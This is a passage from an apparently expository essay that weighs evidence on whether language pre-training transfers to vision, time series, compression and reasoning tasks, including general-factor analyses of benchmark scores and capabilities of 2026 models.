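The best mixture had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. With visual text at 30% and reasoning text still at 60%, the score fell to 31.6. Han and colleagues concluded that a little visual description is crucial but its benefit soon levels off, while reasoning text keeps helping until it makes up about three-quarters of the mixture.

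The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because all 30 mixtures scored within two points of each other and each score comes from one random seed. The benefit of some visual text looks more reliable. At each of the eight shares of reasoning text that Han and colleagues tried, raising visual text from 5% to 15% improved the score by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This is evidence that descriptions of the visible world teach a model something useful for vision, though the effect is small.

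Reasoning text can help with image questions without teaching the model anything visual. The questions and answers are in words, so a model that reasons better in words should do better once the encoder has supplied the picture. Han and colleagues described reasoning as a skill that works in any modality. When they asked models to explain their answers, a judge model rated 4.5% of the explanations as sound if the training text had no code reasoning, and still only 9.5% if it was all code reasoning.

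They then trained two larger models, with 7 billion weights each, on a trillion tokens. One model's training data was about 33% reasoning text and 22% visual text, and the other's was 52% reasoning text and 15% visual text.

| Kind of test | 33% reasoning, 22% visual | 52% reasoning, 15% visual |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Science and mathematics with pictures | 28.4 | 29.0 |
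| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Counting, space and depth | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| **Average** | **37.3** | **38.6** |

These results don't fit the paper's explanation very well. Han and colleagues classed general questions and reading as mostly testing perception, and the other two kinds as mostly testing reasoning. Yet the model trained on the mixture with more reasoning text improved most on perception. That model was also better at predicting text, so it may just have been the better language model overall.

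The best evidence for visual knowledge comes from another test, in which models chose which of four objects or scenes appeared in a picture. The model trained on general web text did best, especially with small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggested this was because web text mentions a huge variety of things, including details that other sources leave out. Knowing more about the names of objects would help on this test, but practice with brackets presumably wouldn't.

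### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed a broader reason why text might teach a model about the visible world. Pictures and sentences come from the same reality, so networks trained on either may converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

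To test this, researchers compare which things two models treat as similar. They take $n$ captioned pictures, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record an internal vector for each. For picture $i$, they find the $k$ pictures with the most similar vectors, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and for its caption the $k$ most similar captions, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

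$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose $k=3$ and the pictures nearest to a photograph of a fox show a wolf, a dog and a cat. If the captions nearest to the fox's caption describe the wolf, the dog and a henhouse, the lists share two of three items, so the fox contributes 2/3 to the average.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbors in language models and vision models. They found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models in this setup. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.1 neighbors by chance.

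With so few pictures, two models can agree simply because they have few options, as when a collection contains only a few cars and both models match each car with another car. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. A vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

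The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the size of the collection. They concluded that text and image models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions improved the agreement between the models only up to 100 to 250 words.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a separate fault in the measurements. Models with longer vectors can look more similar by chance, and models with more layers have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for both, Gröger et al. randomly re-paired the pictures and captions many times and recorded the scores that arose without any real relationship.

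After this correction, the correlation between the language model's strength and a measure of overall arrangement fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that models converge on which things are neighbors but not on the distances between them. But they used ten neighbors among 1,024 pictures, so the agreement they found could be the same broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues described.

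Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer agree more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, agreement correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.66), and on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on school mathematics. If the trend reflected general reasoning, it should appear in mathematics too, so these results fit shared factual knowledge better.

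Even with good captions, Herbst and colleagues found similarity scores a little above 0.3 between text and image models, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same modality. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect a gap to remain at any scale. By contrast, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

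Strong agreement also doesn't require a very capable model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training treats the same states of that world as matching. A text encoder trained using this idea, with 109 million weights, agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. Agreement with a vision model is therefore a poor measure of general intelligence.

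### Where visual knowledge is the likely explanation

In all these comparisons, the language model receives only captions, not pictures. The comparisons can show that text contains information about which things are alike, but not that text-trained weights help a network process pixels. GPT-2's gains on photographs and the agreement between captions and pictures are separate findings, and neither explains the other without further evidence.

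Similarity scores also don't show what a model's vectors represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. If most photographs of dogs show grass, and captions about dogs often mention parks, two models could get a high similarity score on these examples whether their vectors represent dogs, lawns or either one. The paper suggests studying how a model uses its representations in a task.

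Han and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote programs that draw objects and scenes, and vision models trained on the resulting images could then handle real photographs. To draw a bicycle, a model needs some information about where the wheels go, which it can't get from well-scaled weights or training on brackets. Knowledge from text is clearly the best explanation for this ability. But a description of a bicycle and a picture of one have the same subject, so drawing one is not an unrelated task, and the result is weak evidence for general knowledge in Ballout and colleagues' sense.

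To test whether language pre-training helps GPT-2 classify images by teaching it visual facts, researchers could replace every word for a color, shape or position in the training text with a random word of the same kind, choosing a new replacement each time. The text would keep its grammar and most of its reasoning but would no longer associate bananas with yellow. If GPT-2 trained on this text classified photographs as well as GPT-2 trained on the original, those visual facts could not explain the gain from pre-training.

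## Whether transfer behaves as a general ability would

If training on text gives a network something like general intelligence, better language models should transfer more, because they have more of whatever transfers. A model that gains a lot on one unrelated task should usually gain on others too. It should also manage some new tasks from a description or a few examples, without thousands of labeled ones. The rival explanations predict less of this, because good starting weights help only a network that is trained further, and an operation such as copying helps only on tasks that need it.

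### Whether better language models transfer more

Model size made little difference in most of the fine-tuning experiments. T5-Small came within about a point of the larger T5-Base, and GPT-2 barely outperformed a far smaller network on control tasks. Larger frozen GPT-2 models scored higher on CIFAR-10 patches, but larger networks with random weights did too, so the gain from pre-training on text stayed about the same across sizes.

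Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a clearer effect on a task closer to text. They pre-trained networks of many sizes on text and fine-tuned them to predict Python code. Then they worked out how much code this saved, compared with starting from random weights. When code was scarce, the amount was roughly

$$D_{\text{saved}}\approx k\,D^{0.18}\,N^{0.38},$$

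where $D$ is the amount of code used in fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of weights and $k$ is a constant. Ten times as many weights therefore saved about 2.4 times as much code. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that exponents like these might measure how general a model is. But Python's keywords, names and comments are mostly English, so a larger model could simply be using its better grasp of English. The same curve for protein folds or pixel images would be a better test.

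Model size had a weaker effect on time series, which are further from text. Riachi and colleagues found that larger text-trained T5 networks forecast better than smaller ones early in training, but the differences shrank as training went on. Flan-T5 was a worse starting point than T5 despite being better at language, which is more direct evidence against the prediction.

The objection that these tasks are too simple to reward a better language model may hold for running robots, but not for ListOps. T5-Base still got more than a third of its ListOps answers wrong, so a better reasoner had plenty of room to score higher.

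### A general factor in language-model scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that all the tests draw on a single general ability, $g$. Psychologists study this with factor analysis. In its simplest form, it treats each score, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, as

$$z_i=\lambda_i\,g+e_i.$$

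The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on $g$, and $e_i$ is the part specific to that test. If these specific parts are uncorrelated with $g$ and with each other, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for such a factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Here are the correlations among four of the tests.

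| | Story endings | Word problems | School math | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| School math | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |

Without school math, the loading of US history is $\sqrt{0.82\times0.67/0.58}$, or 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.84 for story endings and 0.69 for word problems. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that $g$ accounts for, which averages 71% over the three tests.

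Three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so the fourth test is needed to check whether a single general factor fits. Its correlations with story endings and US history imply a loading of about 0.65. Word problems has a loading of 0.69, so the two should correlate at 0.65 × 0.69, or 0.45. The actual correlation is 0.67, so the two math tests evidently share something beyond the general factor.

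All correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people. The correlations and the general factor may be this strong partly because of the choice of tests. All of them use text, and nine come from one collection, MMLU. Three of those nine, which cover ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. The structure Ilić and Gignac had predicted also didn't fit, so they replaced it with one that did. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, since a model may do well because it was trained on the material.

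Others have found the same result with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between categories, such as math and coding, as within them.

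### What else could produce a general factor

A factor summarizes correlations, which could have several causes. The most obvious is model size, since larger models do better on almost everything. A sample that mixes small and large models will therefore show positive correlations even if size affects each skill separately.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one between people's scores on different tasks.

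Kearns went further and called the general factor an illusory proxy for scale, because a statistical model that included size produced two large factors instead of one dominant factor. The thesis's own comparisons don't support this reading. That statistical model also applied a curved transformation to the scores, to allow for guessing and for scores near the maximum. With the transformation but no information about size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have caused the split.

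Release dates could have a similar effect, because newer models are better at most things. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. It still explained 77% after the trend over time was removed. The component was weaker among models from mid-2024 (77%) than among those from the year before (92%), which Krakauer took as a sign that laboratories had begun to specialize. Each group has only seven models, so the decline is uncertain.

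Krakauer also reported that most of the correlations left after removing the general component are negative, and concluded that models trade some skills for others. But removing the component would produce most of this pattern even without trade-offs. When five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero for every model, so a model with positive remainders on some tests must have negative ones on others. The remaining correlations then have to average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

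Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a larger or cleaner collection improves a model's performance on history, arithmetic and story endings at the same time. Krakauer mentions this possibility, but none of these studies had enough information about training data to test it.

Even without shared data, a general factor doesn't require a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small skills and the sets overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance and every test uses a random half of them. Two tests then share about 25 of their 50 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the correlation between people's test scores. In a language model, the small skills could be matching,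 copying and counting, so the general factor fits the reusable-operations view as well as general intelligence.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability raises every benchmark score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both. Epoch's analysis found one component that accounted for about half the variance and a weaker second one, on which the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. These models were good at operating computers but less good at vision and hard mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without making Claude exceptional at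 advanced math.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds separate skills, such as mathematical reasoning and following instructions. All of them grow with model size and training data, but they benefit from different balances of the two. This is easier to explain with several abilities than with one.

### Whether the gains go together

If transfer behaves as a general ability would, the models that improve most on one unrelated task after language pre-training should also improve most on others. The factor studies don't test this directly, because they compare scores rather than gains, and almost all of their tests use words.

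The little evidence there is doesn't support the idea that models with larger gains on one task also have larger gains on others. Ballout and colleagues compared each of their four language models with the same network trained from scratch. Across the four models, gains on ListOps and pixel images have a correlation of −0.6, mainly because GPT-2 gained the least on ListOps and almost the most on images. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

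In the controlled comparisons, Pythia gained more from pre-training than GPT-2 on both tasks, which hints at a general ability. But Pythia's copy with random weights also did worse than GPT-2's on both, and a weaker baseline can produce larger gains on both tasks without any general ability.

Researchers could test the prediction properly by taking twenty or more language models, training a randomly initialized copy of each at its own best learning rate, and measuring each model's gains over its copy on a dozen tasks without words. If the gains come from a general ability, they should correlate positively across all the tasks. Reusable operations should instead produce clusters of tasks with correlated gains, for example among those that depend on nearby elements.

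### Narrow training and broad gains in people

Psychologists have long tested whether practice at one task improves performance at others. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practice judging the areas of paper rectangles. The participants got better at this, but improved much less, and less reliably, with other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share elements, which is close to the reusable-operations view of networks.

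Some more recent claims are bolder, such as that chess lessons raise children's math scores or that memory exercises raise intelligence. Psychologists call such gains in unrelated skills far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) reviewed the evidence on chess, music and working-memory training. The average benefits were small and mostly vanished when the comparison group did another engaging activity instead of nothing. Similarly, the pre-training experiments showed large gains over weak baselines, but these gains shrank or disappeared against better ones.

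People have a strong general factor, yet training one skill rarely improves their others. So even a genuine general factor among language models wouldn't imply that learning from text helps with proteins.

This comparison is limited because chess is a narrow subject, while web text covers nearly everything people write about. Pre-training may therefore be more like years of schooling than a course of chess lessons. The evidence on chess and music can't rule out broad gains from pre-training, but it is a reason to require good controls before believing in them.

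### Completing patterns without any training

The fine-tuned networks saw thousands of labeled examples, which makes it hard to say what they could already do. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, avoided this problem by giving language models a few examples in a prompt and changing none of their weights. Take this short sequence:

`2 7 4, 7 2; 6 1 9, 1 6; 3 8 5,`

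The answer is `8 3`, because the rule swaps the first two digits and drops the third. Mirchandani and colleagues generated many patterns like this by combining rules such as reversing, shifting and repeating.

| Model | Generated patterns completed |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 (smallest) | 39% |
| text-babbage-001 | 50% |
| text-curie-001 | 54% |
| text-davinci-001 | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69% |
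| text-davinci-003 | 75% |
| text-davinci-003, random symbols | 58% |

These are all OpenAI models, and the first four are in order of size. In the last row, an arbitrary token from the model's vocabulary replaced each symbol, so a digit might become the word "falls." The model still completed most of the patterns, although the tokens' usual meanings were useless or misleading.

Researchers also tested language models on 800 puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, writing each colored grid as rows of digits. The best model, text-davinci-003, solved 85. When random symbols replaced the digits, it solved an average of 44. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the 44, because the puzzles would look quite different with random symbols. But a hand-written program that searched through combinations of grid operations solved 130, so the language model was far from the best solver at the time.

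Formatting had hidden this ability in earlier tests. When 8 and 6 appear side by side in a prompt, a tokenizer may merge them into the single token 86, which loses the pattern of separate cells. Language models had scored close to zero on puzzles formatted this way.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports similar tests of eight language models. Scores rose with size, most clearly within the LLaMA family, and the small models solved almost none of the 400 harder puzzles. So size matters much more when a model works from its prompt than it did after fine-tuning, when it mattered little. Fine-tuning may teach small and large models the same shortcuts and so hide a difference between them.

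These results are better evidence for a general ability than the gains on ListOps. Completing a new mixture of reversals and shifts requires a network to combine its operations, to some extent, on a problem it hasn't practiced, which the experiments with brackets and stacks couldn't show. But the problems cover a narrow range, since each rule only rearranges or repeats symbols. The performance may also not come from text alone. On the grid puzzles, the score rose from 11 for text-davinci-001 to 64 for text-davinci-002, and OpenAI had built the later model on one trained heavily on computer code.

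### Compressing photographs and speech with a text model

A model that predicts the next byte of a file can be used to compress the file. If the model gives the next byte a probability of $p$, a method called arithmetic coding can store that byte in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a byte with probability 1/2 takes one bit. If the model gives each of the 256 possible bytes a probability of 1/256, every byte takes eight bits and the file gets no smaller.

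In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this to test language models on other modalities. They cut grayscale photographs and recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes and had each model predict every piece one byte at a time, with no further training. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original. For PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and audio, it gives the better result from two ways of dividing the data.

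| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 43.4% | 16.4% |
| Transformer trained only on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 215.8% | 228.2% |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. PNG is not a very strong baseline, since LZMA2, a general-purpose compression program, slightly beat it on the same photographs. But Chinchilla beat both by a large margin, and it had only the earlier part of each piece of data to learn from.

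The small transformer made the files more than twice as long because it gave tiny probabilities to bytes that are rare in text but common in pictures and sound. Giving every byte the same probability would have left the files about the same length. Training on text can therefore lead a network to make confident but wrong predictions about other data.

Delétang and colleagues point out that the language models lose their advantage if the compressed file has to include the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it was compressing one gigabyte of data. The model's size matters if the goal is to save disk space, or if intelligence is thought of as finding a short description of the world, but it doesn't affect whether the model's predictions carried over from text.

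In a follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. The networks compressed new data very well if they had trained on that kind of data, even when their own size was added to the compressed size. But they generally did badly on kinds they hadn't seen. Training on a lot of text was evidently not enough to produce the transfer that Chinchilla showed, which probably depends on a much larger network or more varied data.

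The large models could still have carried over something simple. In photographs and speech, the next value is usually close to the last few, and patterns often repeat, so a model that picks up local regularities from its context will compress both. Gruver and colleagues gave much the same explanation for how language models forecast time series without being trained to. A good control would be a network of Llama's size, trained on cellular automata and other procedural data. If it compressed photographs as well as Llama 2, knowledge from text couldn't be the reason.

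### What the models of 2026 can do

The leading models of 2026 are far stronger evidence of breadth than any of these experiments. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

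General-purpose models also solve problems in history. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The models could not have memorized these solutions, because nobody had found them before.

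Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have completed some much larger projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days.

These models clearly do new tasks from a description, as a general ability would allow. But they also learned from images, code and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of their breadth came from text. Developers could have produced that breadth by training the models on one skill at a time. To distinguish this from a general ability, a laboratory would have to train a large model on prose alone and then test it on unrelated tasks.

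A model can also handle many kinds of task without being reliable at them. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small random slips could explain this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. The kind of mistake is more informative, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. If models had one general ability that worked equally well in every modality, extra reasoning should have helped as much with pictures as with text.

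*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Proofs and programs are mostly checkable, and so is a decoded letter, because it either makes sense or doesn't. Developers can also reward a model most easily on such tasks, so we would expect the chasm if much of the recent progress came from training with those rewards. An ability that came mainly from reading would probably be less lopsided, because people write about open-ended problems at least as much as about problems with a definite answer.
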